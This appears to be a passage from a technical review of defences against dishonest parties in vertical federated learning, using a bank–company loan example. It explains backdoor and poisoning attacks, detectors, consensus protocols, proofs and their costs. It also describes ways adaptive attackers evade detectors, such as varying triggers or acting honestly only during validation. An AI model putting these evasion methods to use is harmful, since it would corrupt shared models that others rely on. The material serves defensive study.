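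They support the method with a theorem about mutual information, which measures how much one party's data reveals about another's. Let $P(i,j)$ be the share of customers whom the first party's data place in class $i$ and the second party's in class $j$, and let $P_1$ and $P_2$ be the shares for each party separately. Then

$$I=\sum_{i,j}P(i,j)\log_2\frac{P(i,j)}{P_1(i)\,P_2(j)}.$$

According to the theorem, all three kinds of tampering reduce $I$. For example, if two classes are equally common and honest parties always agree on them, $I$ is 1 bit. If one party shuffles a random fifth of its records, $I$ falls to about 0.53 bits.

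But if that party swaps the two classes completely, $I$ stays at 1 bit, because each party's class still determines the other's. The theorem doesn't cover this case, which Tasneem's cluster swapping resembles. The proof also assumes that every honest party can determine a customer's class from its own data, in which case a bank wouldn't need a partner.

Dou and colleagues' defence, SecureSplit, filters records during training. The server joins the parties' embeddings of each customer into one vector and compares these vectors across customers. It compresses each vector to two numbers, keeping similar customers close together, and then expands them with a non-linear formula that exaggerates the remaining differences. It finds the median customer, draws the smallest circle around it that contains half of the batch, widens the circle by up to two thirds and trains only on the customers inside.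 A median across customers makes sense, unlike one across parties, because each position in the vector has the same meaning for every customer.

With one attacker among four parties, the attack success rate under SecureSplit was 2% to 9%. Dou and colleagues also applied the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum to the embeddings, but these lowered VILLAIN's success on CIFAR-10 only from 76% to 57% and 48%, respectively. The expansion and compression seem to matter a great deal, because the same kind of filter on the original vectors left success rates of 45% to 70%.

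A simple distance filter is likely to remove the embeddings of customers from rare classes along with false embeddings. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Secure weighted aggregation for VFL with malicious passive parties*, try to avoid this. Their server calculates a maximum distance and drops embeddings beyond it. It then gives the rest adaptive weights, designed for "long-tailed" data in which a few classes contain most of the samples. Masking and homomorphic encryption keep the embeddings private. The abstract reports accuracy about 5% to 10% higher than in recent related work but doesn't give the number of parties or attackers.

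### Training a second top model

*FILTER* (Hu, Chen and Wang, 2026) assumes that the top model will probably learn the backdoor. In the last 15 of 100 training rounds, the server trains a replacement that is meant not to learn it. This requires the labels, which the active party already has, but no clean data.

The first of its two filters checks for a trigger that replaces whole embeddings. If a party sends nearly identical embeddings for several customers with the same label, the server assigns random labels to the largest such group so that training can't link the trigger to the target class.

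The second filter relies on the loss. By this stage, the original top model has learned the trigger so well that poisoned customers have an unusually low loss. The server starts the replacement on the 15% of each batch with the highest loss, which should be mostly clean. It then scores each customer by

$$\frac{\ell_{\text{old}}}{\lvert \ell_{\text{old}}-\ell_{\text{new}}\rvert},$$

where $\ell_{\text{old}}$ and $\ell_{\text{new}}$ are the customer's losses under the two models. Suppose a poisoned customer has a loss of 0.01 under the old model and 2.00 under the new one, which doesn't know the trigger. The score is about 0.005. An honest customer with losses of 0.10 and 0.15 scores 2. The server trains on the highest-scoring customers and raises their share of the batch gradually to 90%. In the final rounds, it shuffles the labels of the lowest-scoring 10% to break any remaining link between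 trigger and target.

With two parties on CIFAR-10, the results were:

| Attack | Success without FILTER | Success with FILTER | Accuracy without FILTER | Accuracy with FILTER |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VILLAIN | 91.0% | 10.5% | 72.3% | 70.7% |
| Whole-embedding trigger | 94.0% | 0.2% | 72.6% | 69.5% |
| BadVFL | 73.1% | 23.3% | 71.9% | 70.2% |
| Fixed pattern | 88.7% | 17.4% | 72.4% | 71.4% |

FILTER also worked with one attacker among four or eight parties. Both filters contributed. Without the first filter, the whole-embedding trigger succeeded 85% of the time, and without the final label shuffling, VILLAIN succeeded 55% of the time. BadVFL was the hardest attack to remove. Its success rate on MNIST fell only from 46% to 27%. Hu and colleagues suggest that when a backdoor is less reliable than the model's ordinary predictions, the poisoned samples don't have the low loss that FILTER looks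 for.

The results on financial data are harder to interpret. On the telemarketing records, FILTER reduced every attack's success rate to zero with an accuracy of 88.1% or 88.2%. However, about 89% of the customers in this dataset turned the bank's offer down, so a model that always predicted "no" would do about as well on both measures. Several rival defences also reached exactly 88.1% and zero, which makes it more likely that the models were predicting "no" for everyone. The German Credit data, with 1,000 loan applicants, come closest to the loan example. FILTER cut VILLAIN's success rate on these data from 69% to 9%, and accuracy was 79% with FILTER and 71% without. Hu and colleagues say they averaged five runs, but all the figures for this dataset are whole percentages, so the figures may come from a single run on about 100 applicants.

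Hu and colleagues also retested an earlier defence, CAE, which hides the true labels from attackers by replacing them with blurred ones. In their tests, the attackers already knew some labels. On CIFAR-10, CAE left VILLAIN's success rate at 81% and lowered accuracy by 8 points.

*Universal Backdoor Defense via Label Consistency in Vertical Federated Learning* describes a way to repair a backdoored model without identifying individual poisoned samples. The server reconstructs plausible triggers by clustering, then retrains a small part of the model to ignore them.

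### Ranking parties by their contribution

In *A Robust Detection and Correction Framework for GNN-based Vertical Federated Learning*, Yang, Fan and colleagues try to identify the dishonest party itself. Their method, RDC-GVFL, is for graph data, in which records are linked, as when customers send each other money. Each party's bottom model is a graph neural network, which combines a record's features with those of its neighbours.

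The method assumes that nobody attacks during training. Afterwards, the server asks the parties for embeddings of a validation set whose labels it knows, and calculates how much each party helps. Let $F(S)$ be 1 if the top model classifies a record correctly from the embeddings of the group $S$, and 0 otherwise. Party $m$'s contribution to that record is its Shapley value, a measure from game theory:

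$$\phi_m=\sum_{S\not\ni m}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big(F(S\cup\{m\})-F(S)\big).$$

The Shapley value of party $m$ is the average improvement when it joins, over all the orders in which the parties could join. If the bank's embedding is enough for a correct prediction and the company's is useless alone, the bank gets 1 and the company gets 0. The server adds up each party's values and treats the party with the lowest total as malicious.

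From then on, the server ignores new embeddings from the suspect party. For each new record, it uses the other parties' embeddings to find the most similar training record, then substitutes the suspect's old embedding of that record.

Yang and colleagues tested one attacker among two to four parties on three networks of scientific papers. They identified the attacker every time in most settings and at least 78% of the time in the rest. On the Cora network with two parties, a sign-flipping attack reduced accuracy from 80.1% to 20.5%. Deleting the attacker's embeddings raised it to 53.0%, and substituting old ones instead raised it to 70.8%. The top model was trained with both parties' embeddings, so a model trained on the honest party alone might exceed 53.0%.

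The server always flags a party as malicious, even when none is. Without an attack, RDC-GVFL lowered accuracy on Cora from 80.1% to 70.9% with two parties and from 79.0% to 73.3% with four. This loss may outweigh the method's benefit against weaker attacks. Random noise from one of two parties reduced accuracy to 69.9%, and RDC-GVFL recovered less than a percentage point. The calculation takes little compute for small federations, since four parties form only 16 groups, but the number of groups doubles with each new party.

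### Attackers that know the defence

An attack that is adjusted to evade a known detector tests that detector harder than an attack designed for an undefended model.

| Defence | When it acts | Parties tested (attackers) | Detector learns from poisoned data? | Attacker adapts to it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VFedAD | Before training | 2, 5 and 6 | Yes | No |
| SecureSplit | During training | 2 to 8 (1 to 3) | Yes | Yes |
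| FILTER | End of training | 2, 4 and 8 (1) | Yes | Only in its timing |
| RDC-GVFL | After training | 2 to 4 (1) | No | No |
| VFLIP | At prediction | 4 (1) and 8 (3) | Yes | Yes |

*VFLIP* tests an adaptive attacker that tries to mislead the autoencoder. In the last training round, the attacker also attaches the trigger to some customers outside the target class, so that the trigger no longer looks unusual next to their other embeddings. This raised the attack's success rate against VFLIP only slightly. Because the top model learned from the same customers, the trigger's link to the target class weakened, and the attack did much worse against an undefended model.

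This trade-off protects the bank only from attackers that need a backdoor. An attacker that plans to replay genuine embeddings at prediction has no trigger to weaken, so it could still mislead the autoencoder in the last round. *VFLIP* did not test this attack.

Dou and colleagues tested SecureSplit against an attacker that has full knowledge of it and searches for the strongest trigger that still falls inside the server's circle. The attack succeeded 5% to 8% of the time with one attacker among four parties, and 14% of the time with three among eight. But this attacker adjusts only the trigger's strength. It might do better if it also changed the trigger's shape, since the filter's unusual geometry determines which embeddings fall inside the circle.

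Attackers did not benefit against FILTER from starting at round 90, after the defence had begun, or from stopping at round 97, before the final shuffling. They could evade FILTER more directly by varying the trigger so that no two embeddings are nearly identical. The server treats embeddings as identical only if they are within a distance of 0.001 of each other. When Hu and colleagues set that distance to zero, the whole-embedding trigger succeeded 95% of the time.

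RDC-GVFL would probably be the easiest to evade. Yang and colleagues assume that the attacker doesn't know about the validation check and misbehaves during it as it does at other times. A company that answered honestly during the check and lied afterwards would pass.

Newer attacks avoid the behaviour that these defences detect. In the attack by Liu and colleagues, the attacker trains honestly and replaces embeddings only at prediction, so FILTER and SecureSplit would find nothing to remove. Eight existing defences had little effect on this attack, and a defence that Liu and colleagues designed for the prediction stage struggled on the more complex datasets. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) train the attack in *Silent Poisoning* to keep its embeddings statistically similar to honest ones, and report high success rates with little chance of detection. *General test-time backdoor detection in split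 neural network-based vertical federated learning* (2025) also concludes that earlier VFL defences either do not address the latest attacks or have limited effect.

### Honest data that look false

VFLIP and VFedAD both treat data as suspect if it can't be predicted from the other parties' data, but this may be exactly the data the bank wanted from its partner. For example, an applicant may have almost no savings but a large share portfolio. The bank's records suggest a small portfolio, so the company's honest embedding produces a large error. If VFLIP deletes it, the autoencoder fills in the portfolio of a typical applicant with low savings, and the bank may refuse a loan that it should have granted.

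If honest prediction errors followed a bell curve, about 2.3% of them would exceed VFLIP's usual threshold. With at least three parties, a single large error isn't enough to delete an embedding, which reduces false alarms. But the errors are not independent, because an unusual portfolio will probably cause large errors in every other party's predictions at once.

FILTER can make the opposite mistake and penalise customers for being too similar. If many of the bank's customers own no shares, the company has the same features for all of them and sends the same embedding. FILTER would treat this as a trigger and assign random labels to the largest group. RDC-GVFL goes further and replaces every embedding from an honest party if that party contributes least.

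A small fall in average accuracy can hide these errors. The VFLIP and FILTER experiments report accuracy over all test samples, and the VFedAD experiments report it over the samples left after screening. None reports accuracy separately for the customers whose records differ most from what the other parties would predict. A bank would need to measure accuracy for that group to know whether a defence had removed the benefit of working with the company.

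### Adversarial training

Adversarial training doesn't try to identify anyone. It prepares the model for small, harmful changes by adding them to the training data. For each customer, the parties look for changes $\delta^{(m)}$ to their features, no larger than a limit $\varepsilon$, that increase the loss as much as possible. The model then trains on the altered features:

$$\min_{\theta_0,\dots,\theta_M}\ \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\ \max_{\lVert\delta_i^{(m)}\rVert\le\varepsilon}\ \ell\Big(G\big(g_1(x_i^{(1)}+\delta_i^{(1)}),\dots,g_M(x_i^{(M)}+\delta_i^{(M)})\big),\,y_i\Big).$$

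The search for harmful changes usually takes several small steps. To take one, the company needs to know how a change in its features would affect the loss:

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial \delta^{(m)}}=\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial h^{(m)}}\,\frac{\partial h^{(m)}}{\partial \delta^{(m)}}.$$

The company can calculate the second factor itself, but the first comes from the bank, so the company has to send a new embedding and wait for a new gradient at every step. With ten steps, each batch needs ten extra exchanges before the model is updated.

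*Accelerated Vertical Federated Adversarial Learning Through Decoupling Layer-Wise Dependencies* (Man, Bai and colleagues, 2025) introduces DecVFAL, a method that reduces the waiting. The company takes several steps with the same gradient before asking for a new one. In the small loan model from earlier, the company's feature was 2, its weight was $-0.2$ and the bank's gradient was about $-0.35$. If the company raises the feature to 2.5, the correct gradient becomes about $-0.38$, so the old one is still close. DecVFAL also uses slightly outdated values so that different parts of the network can calculate their gradients at the same time.

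Man and colleagues prove that the average error of this procedure shrinks at the rate $O(1/\sqrt{K})$ over $K$ training steps, the same rate as for ordinary VFL. They measured a speed-up of about three to ten times over other adversarial training, and describe the resulting robustness as competitive. If other adversarial training took 11 times as long as ordinary training, DecVFAL would still take between 1.1 and 3.7 times as long as ordinary training.

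*CE-VFAL* (Man, Fang and colleagues, 2026) also reuses gradients, and makes each exchange smaller. The company sends an embedding and a slightly altered copy, and the bank returns the difference in loss, a single number. The company estimates the gradient from several of these differences, much as the generation attack estimates slopes from predictions. The estimates add some error, but Man and colleagues prove that training still converges. The abstract reports a significant reduction in communication but gives no figure.

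Both methods make adversarial training more practical, but they don't make it a defence against Byzantine parties. Each party has to search honestly for harmful changes to its own features, but the company could submit harmless ones. The limit $\varepsilon$ suits an outsider who can slightly alter a few of the company's records, whereas the company itself can send any embedding. In CoPur's experiments on NUS-WIDE, adversarial training gave almost no protection against a targeted attack of unlimited size.

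## Protocols that verify or replicate the computation

Detectors such as VFLIP check whether an embedding looks plausible. Engineers of fault-tolerant systems usually run several copies of an untrusted machine and compare the results instead, or they require the machine to prove that it calculated correctly. In VFL, replication suits the server, because any machine with the same messages can repeat its work. Each company has to supply a proof, because no one else can compute its embedding.

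### Practical Byzantine fault tolerance

Practical Byzantine fault tolerance (PBFT), which Miguel Castro and Barbara Liskov published in 1999, lets a group of machines act as one reliable server. Each machine, or replica, keeps its own copy of the server's data. Honest replicas get the same results if they carry out the same requests in the same order, and PBFT makes them agree on that order even if $f$ of the $3f+1$ replicas are Byzantine. Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *EByFTVeS*, outline its three phases:

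1. **Pre-prepare.** One replica, the leader, gives a request a number and sends it to the others.
2. **Prepare.** Each replica that accepts the proposal tells all the others, and waits until $2f+1$ replicas back the same proposal.
3. **Commit.** It then announces that it is ready, and carries out the request once it has $2f+1$ matching announcements.

The client accepts a result once $f+1$ replicas report it, since at least one of them is honest. If the leader stalls, the replicas vote to replace it.

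A lying leader may send different requests to different replicas under the same number, like the treacherous commander. But any two groups of $2f+1$ replicas share at least

$$2(2f+1)-(3f+1)=f+1$$

members, so at least one honest replica belongs to both. An honest replica backs only one proposal per number, and two conflicting proposals therefore can't both succeed. The commit phase protects the decision against a change of leader, because enough honest replicas know of it to make the next leader keep it.

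PBFT replicas can authenticate their messages, yet PBFT needs as many replicas as the Byzantine Generals Problem needs generals when messages are unsigned. This is because the generals can tell when a message is overdue, whereas a PBFT replica can't distinguish a crashed machine from a slow one. It therefore has to act after receiving messages from $2f+1$ replicas. Up to $f$ of these may send false messages, so the remaining $f+1$ are just enough to outnumber them.

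With $R$ replicas, one request takes $R-1$ proposals, $(R-1)^2$ prepare messages and $R(R-1)$ commit messages, or $2R(R-1)$ in total. Four replicas exchange 24 messages, seven exchange 84 and 31 exchange 1,860. A training run may need a request for every batch, so the communication load quickly becomes heavy in large groups.

### A ledger in place of the server

An intruder who takes over an ordinary VFL server can falsify the total of the embeddings or send the parties inconsistent gradients. If the server is replicated, the intruder has to control at least a third of the replicas to do this. Every party receives the same results, and the replicas keep a common record of who sent what, which helps if the bank and the company later disagree. A blockchain provides such a record, and its smart contracts, programs that all the replicas run, can do some of the server's arithmetic.

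The VFL survey by Yang and colleagues lists VFLChain (2022), which is for sharing data in edge networks, and BlockLearning as two early systems of this kind. Dias built BlockLearning from the Ethereum blockchain and the machine-learning library TensorFlow (*BlockLearning Framework Master Thesis*, 2022). The system replaces the central coordinator and makes each contribution traceable. It was mainly for horizontal learning, with a vertical version as a proof of concept. In a follow-up, Dias and Nirvana Meratnia measured accuracy, running time, and the cost and delay of transactions on vertically split data (*BlockLearning Framework for Blockchain-Based Vertical Federated Learning*, Dias, 2023).

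Tran, Zachariah and colleagues (2024), in *A Differentially Private Blockchain-Based Approach for Vertical Federated Learning*, let a smart contract add up the embeddings. The ledger shows every embedding to every participant, so the parties add noise first. To report a number $a$ between $-C$ and $C$, a party in effect tosses a biased coin $b$ times and sends the number of heads. The chance of heads is $\tfrac12+\beta a/C$, where $\beta$ is at most a quarter. If the contract counts $Q$ heads in total, the parties estimate the sum as

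$$\frac{C}{\beta b}\left(Q-\frac{bM}{2}\right).$$

In the small loan model, the bank's output was 1.0 and the company's was $-0.4$. With $C=1$, $\beta=\tfrac14$ and $b=16$, the bank reports 12 heads on average and the company 6.4, and the formula turns the total of 18.4 into the correct score, 0.6. In any one round, however, the noise has a standard deviation of about 0.65, which is larger than the score. Extra tosses reduce the noise but reveal more about the embeddings. Tran and colleagues report high accuracy on breast-cancer and hospital records, but slower training because the contract adds the counts on the blockchain.

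The contract adds up the reports without checking whether they are true. A company that ignores the coin and reports 0 or 16 heads contributes $-2$ or $+2$, twice the honest maximum. Nobody can prove that it cheated, because an honest party could occasionally toss the same result. If the company can also read the bank's report before sending its own, it can choose the outcome. When the bank reports 12, the company can push the score down to $-1$ or up to 3, giving a repayment chance of 27% or 95%.

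One party still runs the top model in this system, and Tran and colleagues do not aim to protect that model. Replicas could check the top model's updates only if they had the labels, which the bank wants to keep private.

Two firms don't have enough independent machines for PBFT either. If the bank and the company each run two of the four replicas, either firm can defeat the protocol. They would need at least two outside operators.

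### Commitments and verifiable shares

The parties can stop the company from adapting its message to the bank's by making everyone commit to a message before anyone reveals theirs. *SoK* (2024), a survey of verifiable federated learning, describes a commitment as hiding, so others learn nothing about the value, and binding, so the sender can't change it later.

One common form commits to a number $x$ by publishing

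$$C=g^x k^r \bmod p,$$

where $p$ is a prime, $g$ and $k$ are fixed public numbers and $r$ is random. With toy values $p=23$, $g=2$ and $k=3$, a company with feature $x=2$ and $r=5$ computes $2^2\cdot3^5=972$ and publishes the remainder after division by 23, which is 6. Other features also give 6 with a suitable $r$, so the commitment doesn't reveal the feature. Real systems use primes with hundreds of digits, and the company then can't find a second pair that fits.

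Commitments also address a weakness of FedVS, where a Byzantine party could hand out shares that don't lie on a single curve. In the earlier example, worker $j$'s share of the secret 3 was $3+2j$. Whoever hands out the shares now also publishes $g^3$ and $g^2$. Worker 4 receives 11 and checks that

$$g^{11}=g^3\cdot(g^2)^4.$$

In verifiable secret sharing, a party that distributes shares also publishes commitments, and each worker checks its share against them. A false share fails this check. A dishonest party could still send different commitments to different workers, and each worker's check would succeed against its own copy. This is the Byzantine Generals Problem, and the workers can solve it by sending all commitments through a consensus protocol such as PBFT.

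### EByFTVeS and the delayed share

Li and colleagues found that parties could still cheat by waiting, even when everybody sees the same commitments. In their setting, each party trains a copy of the same model, splits its updates into shares and puts the shares on a Byzantine-fault-tolerant ledger. The attacker uses a victim's shares on the ledger to reconstruct the victim's update. It then builds a false update that differs from the victim's as much as the victim's similarity check allows, and publishes it at the last moment with valid commitments. If the check requires a cosine similarity of at least 0.5, the false update can point 60 degrees away from the victim's.

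EByFTVeS accepts only updates whose commitments arrive within a set period. It also adds a phase to PBFT in which each participant sends the leader a list of the messages it has received. The leader must include every message that appears on more than $f$ lists, and the other participants repeat the calculation to check that the leader did.

Li and colleagues tested three networks on three image collections. The table gives three of the nine results, with the number of rounds each model needed to reach a set accuracy:

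| Test | No attack | Attack | Attack with EByFTVeS |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, small network | 63.7%, 66 rounds | 60.8%, 115 rounds | 63.8%, 69 rounds |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet | 70.5%, 24 rounds | 67.7%, 43 rounds | 70.5%, 27 rounds |
| Fashion-MNIST, ResNet | 90.5%, 23 rounds | 89.4%, 48 rounds | 90.6%, 22 rounds |

The attack mainly slowed training and never reduced accuracy by more than 2.9 points. It's unclear how much the deadline contributed to the recovery, because EByFTVeS also encrypts each share for its recipient, and Li and colleagues did not test the two changes separately. The encryption by itself should stop the attacker from reading the victim's update.

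They also report that EByFTVeS added up emissions data from three organisations in 0.004 to 0.022 seconds, while MASCOT, a general protocol for secure computation, took 135 to 1,553 seconds. The comparison is lopsided because MASCOT does heavy computation to prepare for multiplications, which a sum doesn't need, and it detects cheating even if all but one of the participants cheat. EByFTVeS requires $M>3f$, so with three participants it can't tolerate even one cheating participant.

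Its commitments also have a privacy problem. Each published commitment is $g^s$ for a secret $s$, without the random factor $k^r$, so anyone can test guesses for $s$. A model parameter stored in 32 bits has only about 4.3 billion possible values, few enough to try them all.

All the training experiments used horizontal federated learning. In VFL, a similarity check between parties would make no sense, but the deadline for commitments would still stop the company from choosing its embedding after seeing the bank's.

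### Proving that an embedding comes from the features

A commitment fixes the company's features, but the bank also needs to check that the company computed each embedding from those features. Suppose the company's bottom model multiplies its feature by a public weight of 3. The bank can cube the company's commitment, 6, to get $6^3=216$, which leaves 9 after division by 23. Multiplying commitments adds the values inside them, so 9 is a commitment to $3\cdot2=6$, with the random number $3\cdot5=15$. The company sends the embedding 6 and the number 15, and the bank checks that $2^6\cdot3^{15}$ also leaves 9. If the company sends 7 instead of 6, the result is 18 and the bank rejects it. The bank can repeat this check in every round with new weights and the same commitment.

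Here the bank could divide the embedding by 3 to learn the feature. Practical protocols therefore keep more of the calculation secret and use zero-knowledge proofs, which let the bank verify that a statement is true without learning anything else.

A basic one shows that the company knows the number inside its commitment $C$. The company picks random numbers $s$ and $t$ and sends $A=g^sk^t$. The bank replies with a random challenge $c$. The company returns $u=s+cx$ and $v=t+cr$, and the bank checks that

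$$g^uk^v=A\cdot C^c.$$

The random $s$ and $t$ mask the feature. If a company could answer two different challenges $c$ and $c'$ for the same $A$, with responses $u$ and $u'$, it could compute $x=(u-u')/(c-c')$, so it must know $x$. A company that doesn't know $x$ can prepare for only one challenge, and passes only if the bank picks that one. Similar proofs cover sums and products, and a party can combine enough of them to prove that it carried out a whole training step correctly.

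### Pivot

In *Privacy Preserving Vertical Federated Learning for Tree-based Models*, Wu, Cai and colleagues (2020) apply such proofs to a bank and a fintech company that assess credit-card applications together. Their system, Pivot, trains decision trees, which sort customers by yes-or-no questions, such as whether a portfolio exceeds \$10,000. To choose a good question, the parties must count how many customers with each answer repaid. The fintech company knows the answers, and the bank knows who repaid.

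The bank encrypts its labels so that they can be decrypted only by all the parties together. Suppose five customers have labels 1, 0, 1, 0 and 1, and the company's answers for them are 1, 0, 1, 1 and 0. The company adds the encrypted labels of the first, third and fourth customers, whose answers are 1, and gets an encrypted 2 without seeing any label. The parties then convert such counts into secret shares and jointly work out which question separates the customers best.

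Pivot's basic protocol assumes that every party computes honestly. In the extension for malicious parties, each party encrypts and publishes its answers to all its candidate questions before training, and the bank does the same with its labels. These encrypted values act as commitments, and each party must prove in zero knowledge that it computed every later count from them. A company that reported an encrypted 3 in the example couldn't supply a valid proof.

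Wu and colleagues protect the secret shares themselves from tampering with a protocol called SPDZ. Each shared number $a$ comes with a check value $\delta=a\Delta$, and no party knows the key $\Delta$. Suppose $a=7$ and $\Delta=5$, so $\delta=35$. If a party adds 1 to its share of $a$, the number becomes 8. To escape notice, the party would also have to add 5 to its share of $\delta$, an amount it could only guess because it doesn't know $\Delta$.

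These checks work even if $M-1$ parties collude, so unlike PBFT or a median they can protect a federation of two. *Secure and Efficient Federated Transfer Learning* (2019) had already used SPDZ to train a non-linear model under the same assumption. But Pivot's parties stop when a check fails, so a malicious party can always prevent them from finishing. The parties can trace a failed proof to whoever supplied it, but a failed SPDZ check shows only that somebody cheated.

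### What the checks cost in time

The main experiments on Pivot timed only the versions that assume the parties calculate honestly. With 200,000 customers, the basic protocol took 35 minutes, and a version that also hides parts of the finished tree took about 12 hours. Training without privacy protection took under a minute. The zero-knowledge proofs would add to these times.

Measurements on other tasks give an idea of how much a computation slows down when it is protected against parties that break the rules. In *Federated Generation of Synthetic RNA-seq Data* (2026), three parties generated artificial genetic data by secure computation. This protection made the computation 30 to 60 times slower, and the longest run took almost four and a half hours. Sorting took more than half of the time. The overhead was much smaller in *OLYMPIA* (2023), which measured protocols that only add up vectors,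 with 64 participants and 10,000 numbers each. It ranged from 1.5% (59 milliseconds) to 129%.

The gap makes sense because participants can add secret shares on their own but must exchange messages to multiply or compare them. A VFL system that just sums embeddings should be nearer the low end of the slowdown range, and Pivot, which compares many candidate questions, nearer the high end. If Pivot slowed down as much as the genetic calculation, 35 minutes would become 18 to 35 hours. The low figures also come with weaker guarantees, since some secure-addition protocols protect only the privacy of the inputs against cheating, not the correctness of the total.

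Such costs partly explain why designers still often assume that companies follow the rules. *Secure and Privacy-Preserving Vertical Federated Learning* (2026), which spreads the computation over three servers and tolerates one corrupted server, cites the argument that large companies would lose more in reputation than they could gain by cheating. It also describes protocols for parties that follow the rules as a common first step towards stronger protocols.

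Trusted hardware may add less overhead than cryptography. The survey by Yang and colleagues describes processors with a sealed area that can check whether training ran as intended. Data inside that area is unencrypted, which avoids most of the cryptographic overhead, but the processors have limited memory and researchers have hardly tried them in VFL. Wu and colleagues object that some parties may not trust the hardware, and that attackers may extract secrets from side effects such as its timing.

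### What a valid proof leaves open

All these methods prove that a party computed correctly on the inputs it committed to, but not that the inputs were true. A company that commits to invented portfolios can still produce a valid proof. Newer proof systems have the same limit. *ZKBoost* (2026) lets a single organisation prove that it trained an XGBoost model correctly on a committed dataset, without revealing the model or the data. *A Survey of Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Machine Learning* (2025) likewise describes proofs that a model resulted from the declared training procedure and the committed data.

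Proofs would still stop several of the attacks described earlier. In the generation attack, the attacker sends an embedding that may not correspond to any possible features, and in the 2020 backdoor, the attacker updates the bottom model with the wrong gradient. A proof that covers the whole training step would expose both, as well as a party that secretly trained with larger steps than the others.

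Verifying the computation would not stop cluster swapping. Tasneem's attacker could swap the features of its training customers before committing to them, prove every calculation honestly, and then commit to true features for new applicants.

Whether a commitment prevents replayed embeddings depends on when the company makes it. If the company commits to all its customers' records before anyone applies for a loan, it can't later substitute a good customer's portfolio for a bad one's, but if it waits until an application arrives, it can make the substitution before committing. An outside source could reduce this risk. For example, a custodian that holds the shares could sign each portfolio, and the company could prove that its committed features match the signed ones, though the bank would then have to trust the custodian instead.

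### Silent parties

Crash faults don't require these protocols. To tolerate $f$ crashes, a server needs only $f+1$ copies of a calculation, because it can trust any copy that arrives.

*Decoupled Vertical Federated Learning for Practical Training on Vertically Partitioned Data* (Amalanshu, Sirvi and Inouye, 2024) removes the need for parties to wait for one another during training. Each passive party trains a bottom model to compress and rebuild its features, without receiving labels or gradients. Several hosts collect the embeddings and compress them further, reusing a party's last embedding if a new one doesn't arrive. The party with the labels then trains a small model on the hosts' outputs.

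The main test gave each of four parties a strip of every MNIST image. In the hardest setting, a working party had a 30% chance of failing each round, and a failed party had a 10% chance of returning. At those rates, each party was present in roughly a fifth to a quarter of rounds, and all four were present in well under 1%.

| Method | No failures | Parties often absent |
|---|---|---|
| Decoupled VFL | 97.80% | 97.58% |
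| Standard VFL, missing embeddings set to zero | 97.84% | 96.95% |
| Standard VFL, incomplete rounds skipped | 97.86% | 80.22% |
| FedOnce, missing embeddings set to zero | 97.76% | 97.50% |

In FedOnce, an earlier method, each party trains alone and sends its embeddings only once. It did almost as well as Decoupled VFL, though it fell to 92.80% when connections rather than parties failed. Even crudely replacing missing embeddings with zeros lost less than a point.

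This tolerance did not add to the passive parties' running time. Their processes ran for about 56 seconds, compared with 80 in standard VFL, because they made 20 passes through the data instead of 60. Decoupled VFL was somewhat less accurate on harder data, reaching 82.66% on credit-card records without failures, compared with 84.11% for standard VFL. Amalanshu and colleagues acknowledge that nothing in the local training steers a party towards the features that matter for the label.

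The experiments assume that nobody fails at prediction time, so the bank would still need a fallback for when the company sends nothing about an applicant. Decoupled VFL also doesn't protect against false embeddings, and may worsen their effect. If the company sends one false embedding and then stops responding, the hosts may keep reusing it.

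## What the defences cost and what deployed systems assume

Filters, proofs, coded data and replicated servers each add overhead to a different part of VFL. These overheads are easiest to compare using training with no defence as the baseline.

### A baseline

Suppose the bank and the financial company share 50,000 customers, and the company's embedding has 16 numbers of four bytes each. An embedding then takes 64 bytes, and one epoch (a pass through all the customers) takes 3.2 MB. The gradients that the bank sends back take another 3.2 MB. With $M$ parties, one of which runs the server, an epoch takes

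$$2\,(M-1)\,N\,d\,b$$

bytes, where $N$ is the number of customers, $d$ the length of an embedding and $b$ the bytes per number.

These amounts are small, and the parties may spend more time waiting than sending. With batches of 500 customers, an epoch needs 100 exchanges. If each round trip takes 50 milliseconds, the parties wait five seconds per epoch, while sending the data at 100 megabits per second takes only half a second. In their survey of VFL, Liu and colleagues attribute communication bottlenecks in production to long distances, uneven networks and the size of encrypted data.

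### What each defence multiplies

A filter such as VFLIP or FILTER adds no traffic, because the server already has the embeddings, but it does add computation, which can be substantial. If CoPur took three seconds per prediction, scoring all 50,000 customers one at a time would take one machine about 42 hours.

Adversarial training with ten steps multiplies the number of exchanges by 11, so an epoch takes 35.2 MB in each direction and 55 seconds of waiting. Replicating the server on four machines gives the company four receivers instead of one, so it sends 12.8 MB per epoch, not counting the votes the replicas exchange. A dual method sends one number per customer instead of 16. This reduces an exchange covering every customer to 0.2 MB, though training may need many such exchanges. Coding mainly multiplies the amount of data that must be stored.

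The next table assumes four parties, one of them Byzantine, wherever the number matters. Multiples are relative to training without a defence.

| Defence | Accuracy without attack | Computation | Traffic | Storage | Privacy | What the bank must trust |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering or repair | 2 points higher to 9 lower | Extra networks on the server | 1× | Extra networks | Server reads every embedding | Enough honest parties or records |
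| Adversarial training | Usually lower | About 11× | 11× | 1× | Parties receive more gradients | Every party searches honestly |
| Coded data (linear models) | Unchanged | Grows with storage | One score per two customers, after a one-off transfer of records | 4× | Parties hold one another's records | True features at the start |
| Dual methods | Lower if honest contributions differ widely | Depends on the number of rounds | 0.2 MB per full exchange | One number per customer at each party | Shared vector can reveal labels | Honest contributions stay within a set limit |
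| Replicated server | Unchanged | 4× for the top model | 4×, plus votes | 4× for the server's data | Outside operators read embeddings | At most one of four machines is Byzantine |
| Proofs of computation | Nearly unchanged | Up to 60× on other tasks | Adds commitments and proofs | Adds commitments | Features stay hidden | True features at the start |
| Leaving the party out | Loses what the party adds | Lower | None | Lower | Nothing to share | No partner |

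The filters' effect on accuracy ranges from a gain for CoPur on phone and watch data to a loss for RDC-GVFL on a citation network. The datasets differ, so these results can't be used to rank the methods.

Many VFL systems use encryption, which multiplies $b$ but does not protect against false data. With a 2,048-bit key, Paillier encryption, a common scheme that lets a server add encrypted numbers, turns each number into 512 bytes. The 16 numbers then take 8,192 bytes instead of 64, and an epoch takes about 410 MB in each direction. The company can pack all 16 into one ciphertext, which reduces an epoch to 25.6 MB, but the numbers are then harder for the bank to use separately.

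The computing time grows even more. Liu, Fan and colleagues (2021), in *FATE*, timed an open-source VFL platform that WeBank developed for companies. The table gives the seconds per training iteration for two parties, next to ordinary software with no privacy protection:

| Model and number of records | Ordinary software | FATE, one machine | FATE, cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
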